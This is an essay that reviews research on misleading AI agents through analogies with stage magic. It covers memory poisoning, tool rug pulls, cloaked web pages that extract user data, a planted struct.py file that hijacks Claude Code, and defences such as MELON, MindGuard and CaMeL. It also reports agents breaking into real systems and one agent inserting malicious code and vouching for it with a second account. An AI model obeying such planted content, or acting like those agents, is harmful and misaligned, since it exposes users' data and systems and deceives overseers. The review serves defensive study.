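In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given model contained the same text up to that point, so the model's internal state was also the same. When Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Since identical states can't hold different secret choices, the model hadn't chosen an option until it wrote its answer.

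The models reliably recalled a choice that was in the text. When the prompt included "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option and added the pick to the conversation, its later answers favoured that option about 99% of the time.

This changes the meaning of some earlier results, in which researchers interrupted guessing games to ask a model for its secret and took its changing answers as a sign that its belief was drifting. Shkolnikov got similar drift when the model had never written down a choice, and almost none when the text contained one. The model was making up a new answer each time it was asked, rather than misremembering an earlier one.

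The argument applies only to models that reply without writing anything else. A model that reasons in private before it says "DONE" could record a choice there and read it later. Wu's models also made real choices, because they wrote them down. When they wrote only the choice, without reasons, any explanation they gave afterwards was new, even if the second message described the choice correctly. Shkolnikov found that such explanations match whichever choice is in the text, so they are poor evidence of why the model made it.

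### Notes that outlast the conversation

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, its context window, from its long-term memory, usually an outside store that it searches. A model can reread a transcript word for word, but a summary or stored note may leave out where a claim came from. If an email says that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address, the note may record this as the user's preference. Once the email has left the context, the agent, much like Wu's human participants, has nothing to check the false version against.

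Attackers exploit this through memory poisoning, which means getting an agent to store false or malicious information. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents so that an assistant would save a made-up fact about its user. For the attack to work later, the assistant has to write the false note, retrieve it in a new conversation and act on it:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

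DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote to memory 88.5% of the notes meant to influence an agent's actions. In later tasks on a related topic, the memory system retrieved 95% of the notes it held, and the model acted on 80% of those it received. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of about 67% for the share of notes that were written, retrieved and acted on. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 6.5%, 94% and 60%, which gives less than 4%. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately, so these products are only estimates, but their combined results for six models covered almost the same range, from 3% to 66%.

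Most of the difference between the two models came from what they saved to memory. Once a false note was saved, both usually acted on it if it was relevant to the later task. When the task was unrelated, the memory system retrieved the note only 13% to 18% of the time across the six models. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false preference in its usual software set-up, but fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues put it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

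Other experiments report high success rates too. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that were right at least 91% of the time with clean memories, and poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. False information from tools or other agents did more damage than false information from the user. But these rates depend on the test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, which reportedly got more than 95% of its entries into memory, was tested largely in idealised conditions.

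*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent's design matters. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on a series of office, banking and travel tasks. One tool result in the first task contained a malicious instruction, and the attacker did nothing after that. The last column gives the results after another model had rewritten the instruction to suit each memory system.

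| Memory system | What it stores | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it in later tasks | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Same, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
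| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Graphiti stored the instruction about as often as A-MEM but retrieved it much less often. In one banking run, it saved the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which omitted the instruction. Mem0 often lost the instruction earlier, probably because it uses a model to extract facts and discards the rest. The systems also differ in how much text they return, so the table compares whole products and can't show which feature caused the difference.

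Some of the poisoned notes led to further copies. After an agent obeyed a note's instruction, the memory system could save a record of that, and later searches might find both the original note and the new one. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes make an instruction look like an established rule. A person who repeats a false story may similarly grow surer of it, but the agent's copies are separate entries that somebody could find and delete.

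Magicians make spectators forget by adding delay and clutter, and both also weakened most of these attacks. In a longer series of mixed tasks, the agent obeyed less often as more sessions passed, except with Letta, where the rate stayed at around 15%. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the rate fell for every system, and it fell to zero with Letta.

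So the two ways of misdirecting memory carry over to different extents. Forgetting goes in the predicted direction in most of these systems, but a search engineer would also expect an old entry to be harder to find among many others. The psychology of magic would not have predicted that delay would have little effect on Letta, or that Letta would fail completely when its memory was already full of other material. Here, too, forgetting helps the agent, because it forgets the attack.

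Misremembering carries over better, but only to agents that rely on notes. A false note can replace the event it describes, much as a magician's false recap is meant to replace the audience's memory of a trick. Most of the models in Wu's study rejected a false account when they could see the full transcript, though people would probably have accepted it. An agent's vulnerability therefore depends largely on what its developer lets it keep and whether it can return to the original record.

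### Changes after approval

An accurate memory can also mislead an agent if what the agent saw has since changed. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something, somebody changes it, and the program acts as if the check were still valid.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such openings in 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act on the assumption that it hadn't changed. They identified these tasks by examining the correct steps for each one, so 56 is the number of tasks an attacker might exploit, not a measure of how often an attack would succeed. In one set of tasks, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between reading and acting, and the model spent much of that time interpreting what it had just read.

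Web pages give attackers a similar opportunity, because a page can change while an agent is planning its next click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on artificial and real websites and found that the weakness was widespread. Research on the problem in agents is still limited, and in July 2026 *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* listed only these two papers on it.

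Tools can change over a much longer period. In a "rug pull", a provider offers a harmless tool, waits for the user to approve it, and then alters what it does. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them. Because the tool's name and version number stay the same, the software may not ask for approval again. According to *MCP-38* (2026), programs that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for agents, didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

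Rereading the transcript wouldn't help in any of these cases, because it would correctly show that the page was safe or that the user had approved the tool. The agent would have to check the page or tool again just before using it. The rug pull also resembles equivoque. The user did approve "Daily Wallpaper" and the spectator did touch two cards, but someone else decided afterwards what those actions would mean.

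## False assumptions about what is happening

A spectator can see and remember every step of a trick and still be wrong about what happened because she took something false for granted. Agents also take things for granted, and may assume that a web page looks the same to everyone or that a file with a familiar name is the file they expect.

### What audiences take for granted

Magicians use ruses, which give a suspicious movement an innocent reason, and feigned actions, such as the false grab in the French Drop. They back up feigned actions with convincers. For example, after pretending to move a coin to his left hand, a magician can tap that empty hand on the table while tapping a real coin underneath, so the audience hears the coin where it expects it to be.

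Other methods rely on what people believe about magic shows. Audiences assume a trick begins when the performer says it does. In pre-show work, the magician learns something about a spectator before the show and later words the trick so that the rest of the audience doesn't realise he could have known it. Kuhn and colleagues add that people reject correct explanations because they can't believe anyone would go to so much trouble for a small trick.

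Dual reality exploits the assumption that a volunteer on stage experiences the same events as the audience. The magician might hand her a card that reads "Please say seven", then ask her to look at it and tell everyone her number. The magician's words make sense both to the audience, who think the number was her own idea, and to the volunteer, who knows it came from the card and may suppose that everyone else knows too.

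### Seeing a throw that never happened

In the vanishing ball illusion, a magician throws a ball into the air twice, then mimes a third throw with the ball hidden in his hand. *Magic trick fools us but not our eyes* (Jarrett, 2006) describes how Kuhn and Land tracked the eyes of 38 people as they watched Kuhn perform the trick on video. In one version he looked up after the fake throw, as if following the ball, and in the other he looked at his hand. According to Scientific American, people were nearly twice as likely to see the ball leave his hand when he looked up.

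Later experiments suggest that the magician's gaze strengthens the illusion but isn't essential. Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016), in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, note that the illusion remains fairly robust without misleading social cues. It can even occur without the two real throws, so people's general knowledge of throwing must contribute. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that autistic people were significantly more susceptible to the illusion, although researchers had expected them to be less susceptible because they might pay less attention to the magician's face.

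Tompkins and colleagues went further and removed the ball. They showed 420 people five silent videos of a magician. The first four featured a coin, a ball, a poker chip, a handkerchief or a crayon, depending on the group. In the fifth, the magician only mimed taking an object out of a cup and making it vanish. When asked to describe this video, without any leading questions, 32% of people reported seeing an object, usually the kind they had seen before.

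The Gemini models that described a shell game in which the cups never moved may have made a similar mistake. Tompkins and colleagues deliberately built up the expectation with four videos, but the models' expectation, if they had one, must have come from their training.

### An explanation that blocks a better one

Magicians also plant wrong explanations of their tricks. In the Egg Bag trick, the magician seems to sneak an egg out of a cloth bag and under his arm. The audience is sure it knows where the egg is, so it pays little attention to the bag, which has a secret compartment.

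*Magicians fix your mind* (Thomas and Didierjean, 2016) tested such false solutions with a simple trick. A person chose one of six face-down cards, and the magician showed that he had predicted the choice. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Some people had been told beforehand that the magician could influence their choice with his gestures, and they discovered the secret less often than people who just watched the trick. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 80% of them still didn't find it when the experimenters invited them to look for another explanation.

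At first, the experimenters only asked people hypothetically whether they could find another solution if theirs were wrong. When they told people outright that the gestures had nothing to do with the trick, most found the secret. This contradicts magicians' belief that a false solution keeps hiding the real one even after the audience has rejected it.

Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn, in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?*, tried again with a false solution that people would think of for themselves. The magician placed the queen of clubs on top of a deck, announced that it would travel to his back pocket, and then took a duplicate out of the pocket. Three groups of 40 students each saw a different version of the trick, performed live for one student at a time.

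| What the magician did before reaching into his pocket | Found the duplicate | Thought he had hidden the card in his hand |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsily pretended to hide the card in his hand | 12.5% | 82.5% |
| Showed that his hand was empty | 87.5% | 0% |
| Pretended to hide the card, then showed that his hand was empty | 60% | 2.5% |

The last two groups both knew the hand was empty, but 35 people in one found the secret and only 24 in the other. Only one of the 16 who failed still proposed the false solution, and most had no specific explanation.

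Thomas and colleagues suggest that people gave up the false solution but kept an assumption behind it. The idea that the magician is hiding the queen in his hand implies that there is only one queen and that it has to move. When the hand turns out to be empty, people look for another way to move the card instead of asking whether there are two queens. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it would explain how a refuted idea could still keep people from finding the real method.

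They also think the effect lasted this time because people had worked out the false solution themselves, whereas participants in the 2016 experiment were told it. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tricks, which could explain the difference instead.

### True pictures and a false conclusion

In *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, November 2026), every picture is genuine, but together the pictures suggest something false. In one example, a photograph of residents waiting appears beside one of a rescue boat leaving. The pair suggests that the rescuers abandoned the residents, because it omits the evacuation that took place in between.

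The researchers took frames from 61 videos of subjects such as rescues, rocket launches and sports training, and wrote 544 claims that the videos contradicted. For each claim, a team of AI models planned a story, chose and ordered 5 to 12 frames, and wrote captions that described only what each frame showed. The results looked like social media posts from several people. Another model then saw the posts and judged whether the claim was true.

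The team looked for pictures that supported the claim more strongly together than alone. If P is the estimated support for the claim, the gain from showing picture a before picture b is

gain = P(a, then b) − max[P(a), P(b)]

Suppose a photograph of a rocket in flight gives 0.05 support to the claim that the rocket exploded, and a photograph of smoke gives 0.20. If the flight followed by the smoke gives 0.65, the gain over the smoke alone is 0.45. If the reverse order gives 0.30, the gain is only 0.10. This formula guided the team's choices, though the system didn't calculate it for every possible pair.

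Hu and colleagues tested six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and six open ones. The table shows how often, on average, the models accepted the false claim.

| What the model saw | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Frames from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Frames from the whole video, shuffled | 7.9% | 8.5% |
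| The chosen and arranged posts | 61.9% | 68.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 1% with frames in their original order to 64% with the arranged posts. When the models were wrong, their confidence was still high, averaging 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 5.5 independently checked the sets of posts and found that 93% met the rules, which required authentic pictures, faithful captions, and no single post that did much to support the claim by itself.

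Leaving out frames probably matters a great deal, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of frame order, because both comparison sets were drawn from the whole video and so had different frames than the attack did. Shuffling the attack's own frames would isolate the effect of order. Hu and colleagues illustrate that effect with only two cases, both from rocket launches. Putting fire and smoke after the flight made the model accept a false claim in one case but mostly failed in the other.

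This comes closer to reasoning misdirection than most attacks on agents. Each post was true, and all the posts were in the context window, so the model could not have forgotten them. Misperception may still have contributed. On the launch videos, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 72% of the false claims when it was given only the pictures, but 64% when it was given the posts with their captions. Hu and colleagues think accurate captions limit the connections a model can draw between pictures. The captions could also correct a model that has misread a picture.

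The question may also have helped the attack, because it included the attacker's version of events, much as a magician suggests a false solution, and asked whether it was true. The claim alone persuaded hardly any models, but they may have learned from it what to look for in the pictures. Asking "What happened here?" instead would show how many models arrive at the false story without that suggestion.

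Checking posts one at a time is nearly useless because no single post is false. On the sports videos, a detector that examined individual pictures did no better than guessing, and one that examined the whole sequence caught only 21% of the attacks. Asking a second model to review the answer helped more, but at least a third of the attacks still succeeded. In one test on the emergency videos, the reviewer accepted the false claim 69% of the time when it received only the first model's verdict, and 68% when it also received that model's reasons and confidence. But the added explanation worked rather like a convincer, raising the reviewer's rate of highly confident mistakes from 31% to 68%.

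### Pages that only agents see

A website can create a dual reality by sending one page to an agent and another to a person. Browsers and agents usually identify themselves when they request a page, so the site can choose which version to send.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has blogged about prompt injection for years, described a working example in July 2026. Ayush Paul had built a site that showed its attack only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude (Willison, 2026). Anyone who opened the same address in an ordinary browser would have had trouble finding anything wrong.

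Claude's tool for reading web pages had a safeguard against leaking secrets. It could visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an attacker couldn't get Claude to put private information into a new address and open it. The safeguard also allowed links on pages the tool had already read. Paul's site claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by browsing profiles one letter at a time. To reach "Ada", Claude would click A, then D, then A, and the site's record of those clicks would spell the name.

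Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic, which said it already knew about the problem, then stopped the tool from following such links. The attack combined dual reality with a ruse, because the story about identifying users gave an innocent reason for an odd way of browsing.

Documents can have the same double character. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word file that a person would overlook but Microsoft's Copilot would read when using the file as a source. Copilot could mistake the instructions for part of the user's request, and this kind of role confusion is behind many prompt injections. It could then copy the instructions into the document it was writing, and they could spread in the same way when that document was used as a source.

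Both cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the method works but not how often criminals use it. They also suggest that dual reality is easier with agents than on stage. A magician's words must satisfy a volunteer and an audience in the same room, while a user who sends an agent to a website usually sees only the agent's report.

### Attacks without orders

Paul's site and Måløy's document both told the model what to do, but in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that didn't rely on the model obeying a planted instruction. He targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

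1. Claude Code downloads a compressed archive and unpacks it. One of the files inside is called struct.py.
2. It runs a program that loads base64, a standard part of the Python programming language.
3. base64 needs another standard part, called struct. Python finds the file of that name from the archive first and runs it instead.

The attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

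Willison first presented this as prompt injection. A reader objected that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website, and on 30 August Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment" attack. The agent did an ordinary job in an environment someone else had prepared. This resembles magicians' pre-show work, because the deception was in place before the trick appeared to start.

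Shortly before, Anthropic had published a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models, including Opus 5, in auto mode. The two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks and circumstances differed, but they suggest that an agent can become very good at ignoring injected instructions and still be easy to fool about what a file contains.

The boundary between the two kinds of attack isn't sharp. Willison had earlier imagined a software package whose manual includes an instruction to download some files before testing it, using a command that steals the user's data. Such an instruction is normal in a manual, so a programmer who follows it is mistaken about the package rather than about who is in charge.

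### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Agents can also act on a false assumption when nobody is trying to fool them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models were told that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real.

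Nobody was trying to deceive the models in these incidents, so the incidents bear on the role of assumptions, not on deception. An early explanation may have made a better one harder for the models to reach, as it did for the students who knew that the magician's hand was empty but couldn't find the duplicate. Thomas and colleagues could test this effect in students because they had a group that never saw the false solution. To find out how much the word "simulation" mattered, Anthropic would need to give models the same evidence without that word.

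The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem in July, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. It found that they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a public software project, apparently believed the project was part of the exercise, and tried to insert malicious code. The institute couldn't tell how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. The only deception came from the agent, which used a second account to vouch for its own code.

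### How much the reasoning branch predicts

Psychologists don't agree on which tricks belong in this branch. Kuhn and colleagues put the vanishing ball under misremembering, and De Lucas and Duñabeitia put it under visual perception. The trick is a feigned throw, so it would fit just as well under reasoning. The 2014 taxonomy lists false solutions under attention and memory, but Thomas and colleagues, who include Kuhn, treat them as a way to manipulate reasoning.

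Kuhn and colleagues concede that this branch is loose. A larger problem is that every successful deception leaves somebody with a false belief, so "wrong assumption" describes the arranged photographs, the fake struct.py and the supposed simulation equally well, and would have described almost any other failure.

Magicians have had a similar argument about their "Too Perfect" theory, which holds that a flawless trick can leave the audience with only the correct explanation. *Too perfect to be good?* reports the magician Tom Stone's objection that the theory doesn't identify which tricks would benefit from a flaw.

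The branch can make predictions once someone states the assumption in advance. *The Construction of Impossibility* uses formal logic to analyse how a trick produces a seemingly impossible situation. The six-card trick needs only three statements:

- The six cards are all different.
- The person chose freely.
- The magician made the prediction before the choice.

If all three statements are true, the magician had a one in six chance of being right. The false solution about gestures makes people doubt the second statement, but the secret is that the first is false. So people should discover the trick if something makes them question the first statement, but not if it only makes them surer of the third.

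The same can be done for agents, but magic then contributes little. Python programmers already know that a local file can replace a standard one, and web developers know that a site can send different pages to different visitors. Hu and colleagues took their ideas about arranging pictures from film theory and cognitive science.

False solutions are the exception. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that a familiar solution can stop people from finding a better one, but people in those early experiments had only two and a half minutes and often wasted them on the old method. Magicians claimed, more surprisingly, that an explanation does harm even after everyone has rejected it. The 2016 experiment contradicted this, but the later one supported it. The later experiment had no time limit, and only one person in 40 still proposed the rejected idea.

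If this holds for agents, an agent that considers a wrong diagnosis and then sees proof that it is wrong should be less likely to find the right one than if it had never considered the wrong one. None of these studies of agents tested that. A fair test would also need a control group of agents that read an equal amount of irrelevant text, because extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when it doesn't suggest an explanation.

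## Defences for spectators and for agents

Seeing a trick again can help a spectator work out how it is done, which is one reason magicians avoid repeating tricks. A second look helps an agent less, because a model usually retains nothing from an earlier run. Developers have instead added warnings, labels, extra checks and limits on what an agent may do. Like a second viewing, each of these defences works against only some kinds of deception.

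### Seeing the trick again

In *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice* (2018), Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues showed 40 people films of eight tricks, three times each, and asked after every viewing how the trick worked. Four relied mainly on misdirecting attention. The other four used amodal completion, in which the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object. For example, if two short rods line up behind a post, people see one long rod, even when they know about the gap.

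By the third viewing, at least 42% of people had solved each attention trick, but no more than 19% had solved any completion trick. The attention tricks were easier from the start, so Ekroll and colleagues also compared two tricks of each kind that only 5% to 10% of people had solved on the first viewing. The attention tricks still became much easier with repetition. For one of the completion tricks, a rope that seems to be cut and restored, the share who had solved it after three viewings was still 6%.

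The secret of an attention trick is in plain view, and people who have already watched the distraction have less reason to watch it again. To work out a completion trick, they would have to doubt something they seem to see.

Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020), in *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, repeated the experiment online with 75 people and added tricks in which the space behind an object looks empty. In one, a cigarette seems to vanish but is only behind the magician's finger. These tricks held up under repeated viewing about as well as the completion tricks did. People still rated both kinds as magical after working out the secret.

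Kuhn and colleagues say repetition also weakens tricks that exploit false expectations, such as the vanishing ball, but not tricks that rely on ambiguity blindness, the failure to notice that a word or action has more than one meaning, as "touch" does in equivoque. The evidence for the claim about ambiguity blindness is thinner. Pailhès and colleagues saw no fall in people's sense of control when they repeated equivoque, but they didn't ask for a solution after each round, and nobody saw the face of the card until the end.

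Equivoque has been compared to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's Ark. Expertise doesn't remove the illusion, but people catch more of these errors when they only have to look for them than when they also have to answer the question.

### Running a step without the request

Showing an agent the same page again is a poor defence, because with the same text in its context the model makes the same calculation, and only the random choice of words can change the result. A second run is more informative if part of the input is changed.

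MELON, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger.

1. The agent reads the page and proposes a tool call that would send the contacts.
2. MELON runs the model again with the same page but a neutral task in place of the user's request.
3. It compares the two proposed calls. If the second run also tries to send the contacts, the page must have prompted the call, so MELON stops it.

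MELON's run without the user's request is more like a psychologist's control condition than a second viewing. Each check needs another run of the model. MELON is also likely to miss attacks that depend on the user's request, such as a false account number planted for an agent that has to pay an invoice. Without the request, the agent would probably not propose a payment, so MELON would have nothing to match.

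### Warnings to people and to models

In *Don't look now*, Tatler and Kuhn told half of their observers beforehand that they would see a trick, but even these observers tended to follow the magician's gaze. In *Misdirection in magic*, Kuhn, Tatler and colleagues (2008) found that people who knew something about the nature of the trick looked closer to the critical event and were significantly more likely to detect the method. These results suggest that people benefit from knowing what to look for, but they don't prove that a general warning is useless, because the two experiments measured different things.

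Knowledge also has limits as a defence. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that illusions involving amodal completion can persist even when the spectator knows the method. A warning about one surprise can also make people overlook another, as happened to viewers who watched too intently for the gorilla.

Yan and colleagues tried two kinds of warning on models facing pop-ups. The plain warning, in capital letters, told the model to ignore pop-ups and any on-screen instructions to click. The reasoning warning told the model to think about what was on the screen and close the pop-up if it contained nothing useful. They also tested their own defence, LaSM, which changes the model's internal weights. The table shows how often each model closed the pop-up, averaged over different sizes and text colours.

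| Defence | Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated pop-up | Qwen2-VL-7B, related pop-up | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, unrelated pop-up | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, related pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 15% | 69% | 61% |
| Plain warning | 40% | 43% | 29% | 38% |
| Reasoning warning | 96% | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| LaSM | 66% | 68% | 81% | 78% |
| LaSM and reasoning warning | 100% | 100% | 87% | 90% |

The plain warning helped Qwen but made LLaVA much worse. The scoring may explain part of this, since a model that followed the warning and ignored the pop-up still counted as having failed.

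The same scoring makes the reasoning warning look more effective than it is, because every screenshot contained a pop-up and the warning described the correct response. Yan and colleagues say the warning became less reliable on screens that also had legitimate buttons. It was an instruction for handling one known trick, and the same kind of information helps spectators.

### Turning up the middle layers

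Of these defences, LaSM is the closest to redirecting a spectator's gaze. It multiplies the weights in some of the model's layers by a number slightly above 1. For Qwen, it multiplied the weights in layers 7 to 18 of 28 by 1.1.

Part of the effect follows from the attention formula. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so if both grow by a factor of 1.1, the score grows by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21 (leaving aside constants that some models add). In the earlier example with "pay this invoice", the scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 would become 2.42, 0 and 1.21, and the weights would change from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to about 0.72, 0.06 and 0.21. The token that already had the most weight gains more, whether or not it comes from the right part of the screen.

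Yan and colleagues therefore had to find the layers by trial and error. They began with layers 21 to 26, where the model's attention differed most between right and wrong answers, but scaling those layers made the defence worse. Scaling only the attention weights also failed, lowering the model's success rate on a separate set of pop-ups from 8% with no defence to 1%. The rate reached 85% only when they also scaled the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. This result suggests that attention is at most part of the explanation for how LaSM works, although Yan and colleagues describe it as correcting misplaced attention.

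The multiplier needs careful tuning. In another test, Qwen closed 29% of pop-ups with a multiplier of 1.05, 95% with 1.10 and 16% with 1.30.

LaSM did less well on longer tasks. Yan and colleagues took 224 phone tasks that a model called OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could complete without error, then added one pop-up to each. The model completed 42 of them with no defence, 55 with a safety warning, 68 with LaSM and 59 with both. With LaSM, it closed the pop-up in about 94 tasks but failed roughly 26 of those because of a later mistake. Without any defence, it finished nearly every task in which it closed the pop-up. LaSM evidently makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary steps, even though its accuracy on individual steps fell only from 80% to 79%.

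### Labels on untrusted text

Many injections succeed because a model mistakes a stranger's words for its user's. The obvious remedy is to label the stranger's words. In 2024, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a set of methods for this called spotlighting. The developer can put markers around a document, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text. The developer also explains the label in the model's instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the labelled text.

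In tests on models that are now old, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The encoded version needs a model that can decode the text reliably, so a weaker model may perform worse on its task.

The special character that spotlighting puts between words changes what the model can infer about their source. Despite its name, the technique has little to do with salience, or how important the words look. Ye and colleagues used probes and found that models identify a speaker more by style than by tags, which is a reason to doubt simple markers. A label that runs through the whole text should be harder to overlook or forge than one at each end.

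### Tracing a tool call to its source

A label can't help if the malicious instructions appear somewhere the model is supposed to trust. Agents usually read a description of every available tool before they start work. An attacker can offer a harmless-looking tool with an instruction in its description to read the user's private key before creating any folder. The agent then uses a legitimate tool to read the key, so the attack works even if the agent never runs the attacker's tool.

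Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to catch this in *MINDGUARD* by measuring which text the model attended to as it wrote the call. They first remove attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. For each source, such as the user's request or one tool's description, they then square the remaining attention weights and add them up. Squaring keeps many tiny weights from looking like one strong influence. Ten weights of 0.01 have the same sum as a single weight of 0.1, but after squaring, the single weight counts ten times as much as the ten combined.

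MindGuard then calculates a ratio for every tool that the agent didn't call:

ratio = influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

Suppose the agent calls a file reader. If the user's request has an influence of 0.2, the file reader's description 0.3 and the attacker's tool description 0.6, the ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would block the call and name the attacker's tool as the source.

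At that threshold, MindGuard caught 91% of the poisoned calls by Qwen3-8B, or about 62 of 68. It raised false alarms on 0.9% of calls in which the model had read a poisoned description but not acted on it, and on none of the calls with clean descriptions. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 caught about four more attacks but raised the first false alarm rate from 0.9% to 13%. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95% of the time on every model tested. It added less than a second and did better than MELON in the same comparison.

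MindGuard's result is surprisingly good for a method that reads attention weights, given that Attention Tracker did little better than guessing on AgentDojo. MindGuard starts from the words of the call and compares several sources, whereas Attention Tracker uses only the last token of the prompt. The result is also consistent with Gupta and Tembey's finding that attention shifts more when a model follows an attack than when it ignores one.

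Wang and colleagues concede that attention isn't strictly causal. They argue, without testing it, that an attacker would struggle to influence a call while drawing almost none of the model's attention. The defender needs access to the model's internal weights, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use MindGuard unless the provider runs it.

### Asking someone else

A second model can check the first one's work. Research on the Moses illusion offers some support, since people find more errors when finding errors is their only job. In Shin's radiology tests, a reviewer with that job caught every dangerous finding the first model had left out.

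The question the reviewer is given matters, though. Shin's reviewer knew to look for omissions. In Hu and colleagues' tests with misleading photographs, the reviewer had to judge the attacker's own claim and often accepted it. An open question would at least keep that claim out of the reviewer's instructions, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of question. It also wouldn't help much if both models saw only the pictures the attacker had selected, because the reviewer still couldn't see what was left out.

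### Deciding the actions in advance

All of these defences depend on a model, or some measurement of a model, detecting that something is wrong. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead assumes that a model reading untrusted text may be fooled, and tries to prevent harm even if it is.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna the report mentioned in Friday's meeting notes.

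1. A planning model reads the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the name of the report, fetches the file and emails it to Anna.
2. When the program reaches the notes, a different model reads them and returns the name. This model has no tools, so an order hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from. Anna's name came from the user, and the report's name came from the notes.
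4. Before each action, the software checks this record against a set of rules. One rule might be that the recipient of an email has to come from the user. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The notes can't add a step to the program, however persuasive they are, but they can still supply a false value. If an attacker has replaced the report's name in the notes with that of a confidential file, the plan will fetch the wrong file, and the user is safe only if some rule prevents Anna from receiving it.

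CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write its rules, and users may have to approve actions that turn out to be harmless. The design is especially awkward when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list in an email, because the planner can't work out the steps before reading it.

Wang and colleagues point out another gap. The planner has to read the tool descriptions to know which tools exist. If a description contains an instruction to send every email to the attacker, the planner may write the attacker's address into the program. CaMeL treats anything the planner writes as coming from the user, so the address passes the check. They propose using MindGuard to trace the address back to the description, but they illustrate this with one case and don't measure how often it works.

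A fixed plan would probably have done little to stop the struct.py attack on Claude Code either, because running a Python program was permitted.

### Where the ideas came from

These defences came from computing rather than from research on magic. MindGuard adapts the program dependence graph, which software engineers use to trace how one part of a program affects another. CaMeL applies established software security methods, and LaSM began with heat maps of a model's attention.

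The vocabulary of magic can describe some of these defences after they have been designed. CaMeL works a little like an outcome force used by the defender, because the range of possible actions stays the same however the untrusted text affects the second model. But a security engineer who had never heard of forcing would design CaMeL the same way.

Managing salience is the defence most likely to have been drawn from magic, and its results are mixed. LaSM helps when a pop-up competes with something useful on the screen. According to Yan and colleagues, it often fails when the screen is otherwise nearly blank, perhaps because the model has nothing else to favour. Making the warning conspicuous helped one model and hurt the other. Managing salience also helps little when the agent mistakes planted text for a legitimate order, because the agent has already noticed the text.

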